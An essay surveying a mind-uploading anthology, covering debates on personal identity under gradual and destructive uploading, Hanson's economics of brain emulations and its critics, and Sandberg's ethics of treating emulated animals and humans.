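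A critic might say instead that survival comes in degrees, and that Dave survives each month almost completely but dies slowly over eight years as the small losses add up. Chalmers answers that living brains also replace their matter over the years, so by the same reasoning everyone might be dying slowly in ordinary life. A biological theorist can point out, though, that a brain stays alive as it renews its molecules, while Dave ends up with circuits that aren't alive.

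Chalmers also gives a positive reason to think Dave survives. If Dave stays conscious throughout, no single replacement interrupts his experience, so one stream of consciousness runs from beginning to end. Chalmers considers this an extremely strong basis for saying Dave remains one person.

He then speeds up the process. If Dave can survive replacement over 100 months, he can presumably survive it over hours, then minutes, then seconds. The limit is replacing the whole brain at once, which is instant destructive uploading. By this reasoning Dave survives a procedure that would kill him according to the first argument, so at least one of the arguments must be unsound.

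A pessimist can accept that a person survives gradual uploading but reject the last step of the argument, because the intermediate stages are what keep the person in existence. Similarly, the ship of Theseus seems to remain the same ship when its owners replace its planks one by one, but a duplicate built from scratch seems to be a new ship. Chalmers thinks this is the pessimist's best reply, and that fission is the optimist's best reply to the first argument. He leans toward optimism but would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading. He is "reasonably confident" that people would survive gradual uploading, and certain that it is the safest method.

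### Objections to gradual uploading

Pigliucci thinks that if nondestructive uploading only makes a copy, then destroying the original as well is suicide. According to *Massimo Pigliucci's pessimistic view of mind uploading*, he finds it self-evident that Captain Kirk dies every time he uses *Star Trek*'s transporter. Danaher objects in an IEET post that Pigliucci is repeating Chalmers's first argument and ignoring gradual uploading, on which Chalmers's optimism mainly rests. The criticism is largely fair, but the philosopher Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, credits Pigliucci with the further point that replacing the parts of a brain isn't really uploading.

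Susan Schneider and Joseph Corabi argue against gradual uploading. Their chapter continues an exchange with Chalmers that began with their paper *Metaphysics of Uploading* (2012). They start from general theories of objects. On a substrate view, an object is an underlying thing that has properties, and on a bundle view it is just the properties together. Separately, three-dimensionalists think the whole object exists at each moment, while four-dimensionalists think it is stretched out in time, so that yesterday's Dave and today's Dave are different parts of one object.

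These theories affect what uploading would have to do. If Dave is an underlying thing, copying his properties isn't enough, because that thing must somehow get from the brain to the computer. Under four-dimensionalism, Dave's biological life and the upload's later life could be two parts of one object, but that wouldn't show that Dave had become the upload. Goldwater points out that four-dimensionalists usually count any collection of such parts as an object, including Napoleon followed by the International Space Station, even though Napoleon didn't become the station.

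In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers says that Schneider and Corabi's main argument doesn't depend on choosing among these theories. They argue that objects move along continuous paths, whereas a person uploaded from Australia to the United States would be in one country and then in the other without passing through the places in between.

Chalmers replies that some objects do move without passing through the places in between. Yale University moved to New Haven, and officials could have moved it by decree, without the university passing through the towns along the way. Someone can also copy a database to a new location and erase the original. The Yale example is weak, because a university is where its officials say it is, and nobody can move a person by decree. The database is a better comparison, but it helps only if a person is the same kind of thing as a database.

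Schneider and Corabi say that the gap also arises in gradual uploading, at the "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and the new mind begins. Chalmers thinks they have misunderstood the procedure. He says the brain goes from fully biological to 99 percent biological, then 98 percent, and so on. A complete working system exists throughout, so if Dave moves at all, he moves one neuron at a time.

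They also argue that if gradual uploading preserves continuity of consciousness, engineers could duplicate that continuity in two places, and one person can't be two. Chalmers answers that each new part has to interact with the rest of the brain. A backup that only received signals from the brain wouldn't be part of the same system, and two sets of replacement parts that both drove the brain's activity would most naturally count as one system. Engineers might later separate the two sets, but that would be fission, which is no more puzzling for uploads than for divided brains.

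Schneider and Corabi answer these objections in their chapter and remain pessimistic about both procedures. Chalmers is more convincing about the dramatic moment, because neuron-by-neuron replacement doesn't contain one. The duplication argument is harder to dismiss, because if a stream of consciousness can divide, continuity alone can't guarantee identity. Chalmers concedes in the same reply that continuity is not an infallible guide.

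### Does the speed of replacement matter?

Koene, the anthology's advocate of emulation, rejects the preference for gradual uploading over scan-and-copy. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) argue that either both methods preserve identity or neither does, and they are optimistic that both do.

In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber compares replacing every neuron at once with scanning a brain and building an artificial one elsewhere. Both produce the same kind of artificial brain. The second procedure puts it farther away, but even a replacement neuron sits a few thousandths of a millimeter from where the old one was. Weber argues that it would be arbitrary to say that a person survives a move of 93 centimeters but dies in a move of 94.

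Wiley and Koene then compare instant with gradual replacement. At 1,000 neurons a second, replacing a brain takes about 1,000 days. Engineers could raise the speed in small steps until the whole replacement took an instant. If a person would survive the slow replacement but not the instant one, then either some exact speed is fatal or survival fades as the speed rises. They find both ideas implausible.

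Weber replies that the speed of replacement matters for ordinary objects. A car remains the same car if mechanics replace its parts over many years, but if they throw out all the parts in one day and assemble the same model from new ones, the result is a different car. He explains this by immanent causation, meaning that an object's earlier states cause its later ones. A new part becomes established after working in the object for a while. When replacement is slow, established parts always do most of the causing.

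His example is an object with 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become established. If engineers replace one part per unit of time, three parts are new at any moment once the process is under way, and 97 percent of the causing comes from established parts. The figure falls to 85 percent at five parts per unit, 70 percent at ten, and zero if they replace everything at once. So a faster process also reduces the share of the causing that comes from established parts.

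This gives the pessimist's point about intermediate stages a principled basis, but it depends on the claim that new parts take time to become established. A silicon neuron that works perfectly does its full job from the first signal, and Weber assumes the delay without saying what happens during it. He also admits that he must accept either a sharp cutoff or borderline cases of survival, and he replies that everyone already accepts one or the other for cars and trees. That is a good reply for cars, but it is much harder to believe that there is no definite answer to whether one will be alive tomorrow.

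Naomi Wellington's chapter, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), supports small steps for a different reason. According to its abstract, Wellington examines five methods, which either replicate the brain's structure or reverse engineer it. Whether a method destroys the brain doesn't settle whether it preserves identity, so the claim that it preserves identity needs some further reason. Wellington recommends research into replacing the brain in parts so small that none has any "psychologically relevant structure." No single step would then remove a whole memory or character trait. This avoids sudden psychological losses, but it doesn't answer the objection that small losses of identity add up.

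### Minds as books

The database example works only if a person can move as information does, and Goldwater thinks the same is true of all uploading. A fax machine sends instructions for marking another sheet of paper, and the original stays where it was. If someone scans a novel and destroys the paper, the novel survives because it is an abstract object that can have many copies. Only an image of a painting would survive the same treatment. Goldwater argues that a mind can be uploaded only if it is like a novel, and that under the leading theories of identity it is like a painting.

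Goldwater also denies that gradual replacement is uploading. On this view, replacing a brain bit by bit makes a cyborg and doesn't transmit the brain anywhere, just as replacing a sheet of paper bit by bit doesn't fax it. This weakens Chalmers's step from gradual to instant uploading, which treats the two as versions of one process. But Chalmers's gradual procedure may also send each neuron's processing by radio to an outside computer, so replacement and transmission are less separate than Goldwater claims. And someone who wants to stay alive won't care whether the procedure is called uploading.

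Mark Walker accepts the comparison with books. *Personal Identity and Uploading* (Walker, 2011), an earlier version of his chapter, relies on the distinction between types and tokens. If the word "the" appears 20 times on a page, the page has 20 tokens of one type. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* was a token that is long gone, but the play is a type that survives in every good copy. Walker holds that a person is likewise both a type and a token, and that uploading preserves the type even though it destroys the token.

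Walker begins with the "equivalency thesis" that if a person can survive a move from one human body to another, she can survive a move to a silicon one. This lets him use thought experiments about duplicated human bodies. The thesis depends on the assumption that computers can have every property that matters to being a person. He states this assumption openly and leaves Searle's objections aside.

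Walker's opponents are somaticists, who think that nobody can survive without bodily continuity. In his main thought experiment against them, powerful aliens tell you that within 12 hours a stroke will destroy many of your memories and dull your intelligence. They can't prevent it, but they can make a perfect replica of you with healthy arteries. Only one body may live. Most people Walker has asked would save the replica.

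Walker stipulates that you are entirely selfish, would rather live with the damage than die, and want to finish your novel yourself. This rules out choosing the replica for the sake of your family or your unfinished work. If you still choose it, he says, you must think that you will survive as the replica.

That doesn't follow. A stipulation can't guarantee that the people answering have set their other concerns aside, and someone may want her memories and personality to continue even if she does not survive. Even if the answers are purely selfish, they show only what people believe about survival, and those beliefs may be false. Walker also reports that most of his students and friends would refuse to use Parfit's teletransporter to save a few weeks of travel. His theory explains both reactions, since people would give up their token to avoid brain damage but not to avoid a long trip. But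 the view that a replica is a valuable substitute for someone who has died explains them equally well.

Walker uses another case to remove the fear of an untried machine. Scientists discover that alien technology has always vaporized people's bodies every night while they sleep and replaced them with exact copies, to protect them from radiation that kills within three days. A somaticist must conclude that everyone alive is less than a day old. He expects people to carry on as before, since nobody would disown her children or give up her driver's license on the grounds that she was born that morning.

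They probably would carry on, but they would have little choice. Parents and drivers can keep their roles if everyone agrees to treat today's person as yesterday's successor, whether or not the two are identical. Walker's argument from law has the same problem. He notes that if courts treated replicas as new people, a murderer could escape punishment by stepping into a replicator. That is a good reason to hold the replica responsible, but it isn't evidence that the replica committed the murder.

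Walker's theory handles copies well. If technicians destroy the original and make a thousand uploads, all thousand are the same type and none is the original token, so nobody has to pick the real one. But people, unlike *Hamlet*, change, and two uploads begin to differ as soon as they have different experiences. If a type requires an exact psychological match, nobody remains the same type for long. If it allows some differences, Walker needs to say how many. He has shown that something valuable could survive uploading, but not that its survival amounts to the person staying alive.

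### Whether identity is what matters

Chalmers suspects that there may be no deep fact about survival. If so, he thinks, people's special concern for their own futures may have no rational basis, though he can't give it up himself. If people came to care about their uploads as they now care about their future selves, uploading would be on a par with ordinary survival.

*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that this creates a problem for people who hope to escape death. The usual defense of uploading treats a person as a pattern of psychological or physical facts. But the paper follows Parfit in holding that survival matters only if identity is a further fact beyond such patterns. If so, anyone who adopts the pattern view to make uploading possible loses the reason for wanting it. The argument depends on Parfit being right about what matters, and many people who accept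 a psychological theory still want to live.

In *Should You Upload Your Mind?* (2023), the philosopher Gäb argues that a dying patient wants to know whether the upload's experiences will be hers, and that no list of preserved memories and traits can settle this. Nobody knows what makes an experience belong to one person and not another, so uploading is a gamble. Gäb would still probably advise a dying patient to take it, since she has little to lose, which agrees with Agar's concession about the dying.

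Some people can already make a version of this choice, because companies will freeze a customer's brain after death. Chalmers notes that customers can leave instructions about what to do with the brain as technology improves. If technicians revive it, he thinks it is natural to compare this to waking from a long coma. If they only scan it and run the upload, whether the customer has survived depends on the same unresolved arguments about destructive uploading. A customer who shares Pigliucci's view should therefore leave instructions to wait until technicians can revive the brain itself.

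## How uploaded minds would live and be treated

Somebody has to pay for the computer an upload runs on. In the anthology's last chapter, *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), the economist Robin Hanson applies ordinary social theory to a world where brain emulations, or "ems," work for a living.

### How cheap copies lead to low wages

Hanson explained the economics in the Gizmodo interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* Each human lawyer takes decades to raise and educate, but someone who trains one em as a lawyer can make a billion copies, all of them good lawyers.

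If these lawyers earn more than they cost to run, anyone with a spare computer can profit by running another copy, which competes for work with the existing copies. Copying continues until the wage falls to roughly the cost of an em. In Hanson's formula, that cost includes renting and powering the hardware, a share of the training, and any extra pay needed to get two productive ems to compete for the job. The training share soon becomes tiny. If training costs $10 million and employers run a million copies, each copy's share is $10. That wage is enough to keep an em running but far too low to support a human.

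The same competition produces clans, Hanson's word for all the copies of one person. If a copy of the best lawyer costs no more than a copy of the second best, employers have little reason to choose the second best. A small difference in ability can decide who gets most of the work, so a few very productive people are copied into enormous clans.

The chapter concludes, according to its abstract, that em cities would probably be toxic to ordinary humans. In the interview, Hanson pictures tall, hot cities packed with hardware, where cooling pipes take up about half the space. Humans would control most of the rest of the Earth and mostly live comfortably on their investments in the em economy. Longer lives would increase wealth inequality among ems, presumably because investments would have more time to grow.

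An em couldn't stand out by its talents or personality, because thousands of others would share them. Hanson expects each em to base its identity on its team and try to show that it is a loyal member, while clans advertise the abilities their members share. He thinks ems' lives might differ from ours as much as ours differ from farmers' lives, or farmers' lives from foragers'.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of the hardware once 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs as ems and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available. The typical em would think 1,000 times as fast as a human. The economy would double every month, compared with about every 15 years today, and 24 doublings in two years would make it about 17 million times as large. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two before something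 else replaces it.

The most disputed figure is the monthly doubling of the economy. Hanson argues that growth would speed up because factories could make workers as fast as they make machines, and he estimates that factories could reproduce themselves within weeks or months. He also argues that farming economies grew faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies faster still, so another jump of similar size would give a doubling time of a week to a month. The economist Bryan Caplan calls these arguments astoundingly weak in a 2016 review on Econlib. He expects zoning rules, scarce resources and jobs that still need a human to slow growth, and would be amazed if ems even doubled the annual growth rate.

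Two earlier jumps are too few to establish a pattern, so Caplan is right to give the historical argument little weight. But the prediction about wages requires only that the supply of ems grow faster than the demand for their work, which could happen without monthly doubling. Hanson doesn't claim much certainty about the details. In the interview *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Fitch notes that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand.

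### Does the scenario need conscious ems?

Hanson says in the 2016 book that he will set aside whether ems are conscious and describe only their social effects. Caplan replies that Hanson tacitly assumes ems are "just as human as you or me." He points out that Hanson calls ems the reader's descendants and says very little about the biological humans alive at the same time. Caplan argues that a truly agnostic author would have given humans about half the book.

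Most of Hanson's economic predictions would hold even if ems felt nothing. Employers pay for work, so copying ems would still push wages down, humans would still lose their jobs, and the cities would still be hot. Ems could still form clans and teams, because an em that behaved like its original would act loyally even if it felt no loyalty. But nothing could be good or bad for the ems, so Hanson's claim that most of them would find it good to be an em would be false. Inequality among them would hurt nobody, and their low wages would just mean cheap computing.

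The fate of humans would then be the main moral question, and it would depend heavily on who owns what. Hanson told Gizmodo that most humans would need assets such as stocks, land or patents to survive, and that those without any "may or may not" get charity from other humans. So the comfortable retirement that the chapter predicts for most humans requires most of them to have assets or someone who will share with them.

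Caplan also argues that employers would copy the most robot-like people they could find, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If so, we can infer little about how ems would love or worship from how people usually behave. Hanson does allow for selection, and expects ems to be unusually smart, conscientious and hardworking, but Caplan's objection still weakens any forecast that applies ordinary social theory to such an unusual group. However, the most productive workers aren't always the most docile, since employers also need managers, negotiators and inventors.

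Humans may lose their property if ems keep human ambitions. Hanson compares humans to today's retirees. Workers don't seize retirees' savings, partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on. Caplan answers that many generations of ems would live and retire within one human year. He estimates that if each generation had a 0.5 percent chance of taking everything, the risk would be around 40 percent a year.

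That figure requires about 100 generations a year. At Hanson's typical speed, an em experiences 1,000 years in one human year, or about 33 generations of 30 years each, which lowers the risk to about 15 percent. Caplan's 0.5 percent is only an illustration, but he is right that, because ems run so fast, an arrangement that would seem very stable to them might not last through one human retirement.

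### A few volunteers would be enough

The em economy could begin even if most people accept Agar's advice and refuse to upload, because it needs so few originals. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's 2016 book, reports that he expects a few hundred people, perhaps as many as a thousand, to supply all the variety the economy needs. A thousand people is about one in every eight million alive today.

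Broderick says in his introduction that as long as some people believe they will survive uploading, they will buy the service as soon as it is available. The supply of workers doesn't depend on whether they are right, because if they are wrong and die, their copies will still go to work, remembering that they chose to upload. A ban in most countries might not stop this, since Hanson expects the em economy to flourish in the few places that allow it.

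The volunteers would have to be very good at their jobs as well as willing. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain and the first subjects to be people at the peak of their careers. They would have more to lose than the dying patients for whom even Agar thinks uploading could be rational. Finding enough of them still seems likely, because there are billions of people to choose from and copies of one excellent lawyer who believes she would survive uploading could staff every law firm.

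The copies might come to regret the choice. Broderick cites two novels, Norman Spinrad's *Deus X* and Greg Egan's *Permutation City*, in which uploads kill themselves on learning that they are copies. He doubts that real uploads would react this way, since they would share their originals' memories and temperament. Employers could also keep copying the uploads who had no regrets. Over time, a growing share of uploads would be comfortable with being copied, but their comfort wouldn't show that their originals had survived.

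### Hanson's forecast after the rise of other AI

In Hanson's scenario, ems arrive while other kinds of AI are still weak. In the Gizmodo interview, he said that researchers he had asked typically thought their own parts of the field had covered only 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human abilities in 20 years. At that rate, he estimated, matching humans at most tasks would take two to four centuries. In the 2016 book, he assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human level when ems appear, which leaves "a substantial era where em labor is in high demand."

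This assumption now looks wrong, since capable AI has come first. Hanson has kept the economic argument and applied it more widely. In the February 2026 post *AI is Acceleration*, he predicts that once AI can replace nearly all human labor, human wages should fall to the cost of running an AI, well below what a person needs to live. He mentions ems only in parentheses, as another kind of worker that could multiply very fast. He recommends that people insure themselves against sudden job loss.

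The argument about wages also applies to AI, because it depends on cheap copying, which any software allows. The chapter's predictions about clans and team loyalty apply less well, because they describe copied humans with human needs for status and belonging. If AI already did most jobs by the time emulation worked, a newly scanned lawyer would have to compete with software that might be cheaper to run, and ems might never dominate the economy.

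### Sandberg on the treatment of emulations

The anthology's chapter on how to treat emulated minds is Anders Sandberg's "Being Nice to Software Animals and Babies." Sandberg trained in computational neuroscience and worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His 2014 journal article on the same subject, *Ethics of brain emulations*, covers both animals and humans.

Researchers would probably emulate animals first. According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, some people hope virtual animals could replace real ones in laboratories. That would prevent suffering only if the virtual animals didn't suffer too, and the dispute between Chalmers and Pigliucci shows how hard it would be to find out whether they did.

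Sandberg proposes a principle of analogy, under which researchers should assume that an emulated animal may have the same mental properties as the real one and treat it accordingly. An experiment that would be cruel to a mouse would need the same justification and safeguards on an emulated mouse. Giving pain relief to software that feels nothing wastes only a little effort, while withholding it from software that feels pain is cruel, and a lab could repeat the experiment thousands of times with one command. Sandberg also thinks that someone who pinches a simulated mouse's tail acts on the same cruel impulse as someone who pinches a real one.

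The principle doesn't require researchers to treat every program as if it could suffer. Sandberg recalled in Live Science that one artificial network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he was stepping on, but he thought a complex enough network might deserve concern. The principle also gives no direct guidance about software that isn't modeled on an animal.

Emulation could make humane treatment easier in some ways. Researchers could block an emulated animal's pain signals completely, or leave out the parts of its brain that process pain. But these methods depend on knowing how suffering works, and an experiment on a whole animal's behavior might need the parts that make it suffer.

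Human emulation first raises the problem of consent. A living volunteer for a destructive scan accepts certain biological death in return for an unknown chance of waking up. Sandberg compares this to assisted suicide and to experimental treatment for terminally ill people, whose desperation may leave them open to exploitation. Scanning someone who has already died avoids this difficulty, but under current law the resulting emulation might be the laboratory's property. A volunteer's advance consent also can't justify every risk to the emulation, because the emulation has to live with the result.

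The first human emulations might well be defective. One might have something like dementia or be in constant distress, and still have enough of a mind to have rights. Doctors already face similar questions about patients who can't express their wishes, but an emulation's operators can also stop it and store its exact state, which ends the distress without destroying the person. They could restart it if someone later found a way to repair it. If nobody ever does, though, storage is no better for it than deletion. Sandberg suggests that volunteers leave advance instructions, as patients do, about when to stop their emulations.

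Even a healthy emulation would be easy to harm. A Gizmodo article about Sandberg's concerns notes that other people could copy, edit or instantly erase it. The article also raises the question of whether an emulation has a right to run in real time. An emulation running at a thousandth of normal speed would be alive, but it couldn't hold a conversation with anyone outside.

### What these duties would cost the em economy

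Hanson's economy depends on the kinds of copying and deletion that worry Sandberg. In the Gizmodo interview, Hanson compares an em who works for eight hours and rests for 16 with a copy who works for eight hours and then ends. The short-lived copy costs a third as much per hour of work, so he expects such copies, which the 2016 book calls "spurs," to do most of the work.

Hanson thinks ems would see the end of a spur, a copy that runs for a few hours, as forgetting those hours, since the em who made the copy carries on. The comparison suits that em better than the spur, because someone who forgets an evening is still there the next day, while nobody who remembers the spur's experience is left after it ends. On Walker's view, a person is a type with many copies, so ending one spur loses little, but if each copy is a separate person, ending a spur kills someone. Reason's reviewer expects some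 spurs to resist because of this, although they would have little computing time to organize a rebellion.

A spur's consent is better than it first appears, because the spur remembers agreeing to the arrangement just before the copying. However, it might change its mind during the day, and a research volunteer normally has the right to withdraw. Anyone following Sandberg's principle would have to take that change of mind as seriously as a human's.

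Employers could store spurs or retire them to slow lives of leisure and still keep most of the saving. Hanson says the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so a retired spur running at a thousandth of a worker's speed costs about a thousandth as much. But the cost would add up quickly if every spur had a right to live at ordinary human speed. An em at 1,000 times human speed lives through 1,000 days in one human day. If it made one spur on each of those days, and they all retired to human speed, they would need as much hardware as the original worker after one human day, and 30 times as much after a month. Storing the spurs would be far cheaper, but most of them might never wake up.

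Hanson and Caplan also disagree about using pain to motivate ems. Hanson argues that employers seldom use pain to motivate skilled workers today, so it probably doesn't work well. Caplan replies that today's workers can quit. Fear of execution was a powerful motive for Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit. Hanson argues against slavery on the grounds that it brings owners little profit when wages are already near subsistence. That removes one motive for owning ems, but a thief could still torture a stolen copy for its secrets, a danger Hanson acknowledges.

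An employer who voluntarily gave every spur a decent retirement would have higher costs than its rivals. Chomanski (2022) argues that the vulnerability of emulations is more a problem of institutional design than of individual ethics, and Hanson's account of competition supports this. If every employer had to follow the same rule, none would lose business by obeying it. But Hanson expects cities with costly rules to lose out to cities without them, and thinks that regulating copying worldwide would require intrusive surveillance. Even if the duties Sandberg describes are right, they could therefore have little effect in an economy like Hanson's.

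### More life, or an end to it

Max More, a founder of transhumanism, hopes for a very different life as an upload. He ran the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, which freezes people after death. The title of his chapter, "The Enhanced Carnality of Post-Biological Life," is his answer to the common accusation that people want to upload because they hate or fear their bodies. According to Broderick, More says people are interested in uploading because they want more life and the greatest possible access to the universe.

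Max More plans to upload and explore the stars, but he also exercised five days a week in the 1990s and reported in 2013 that he was leg-pressing 720 pounds. This shows only that one advocate of uploading likes having a body. Broderick gives a better reason to reject the accusation that advocates dislike the body. He argues that an emulated brain would need rich connections to the outside world, through a robot body or a convincing virtual one. An uploaded person would therefore still need a body, though of a different sort.

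In "Against Immortality: Why Death is Better than the Alternative," Iain Thomson and James Bodington, philosophers at the University of New Mexico, object to immortality as a goal. The best-known argument for that view comes from Bernard Williams's 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case," about a fictional woman who has been 42 for 300 years and is bored with everything. Williams thought an endless life would go wrong in one of two ways. If a person's character stayed the same, she would eventually run out of things that someone like her could want. If it changed enough to give her new desires, she would have little reason now to look forward to satisfying them.

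The argument is much stronger against a life that can't end than against a very long one. Even if More accepts that boredom might come eventually, he can still want the next thousand years, provided that an upload may end her life when she has had enough. Hanson expects ems usually to have that right, even in his harsh economy. Death at 80 also comes long before most people have run out of things they want to do.

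Hanson's forecast raises a more practical problem for More. Hanson expects ems to become mentally inflexible after a few centuries of experience, because brains adapt to particular surroundings and lose the ability to adapt to new ones. A faithful emulation would inherit this weakness. To keep exploring with a fresh mind, More would have to alter how his mind worked, perhaps many times. Williams would then ask why More should care today about what such a different explorer might discover.
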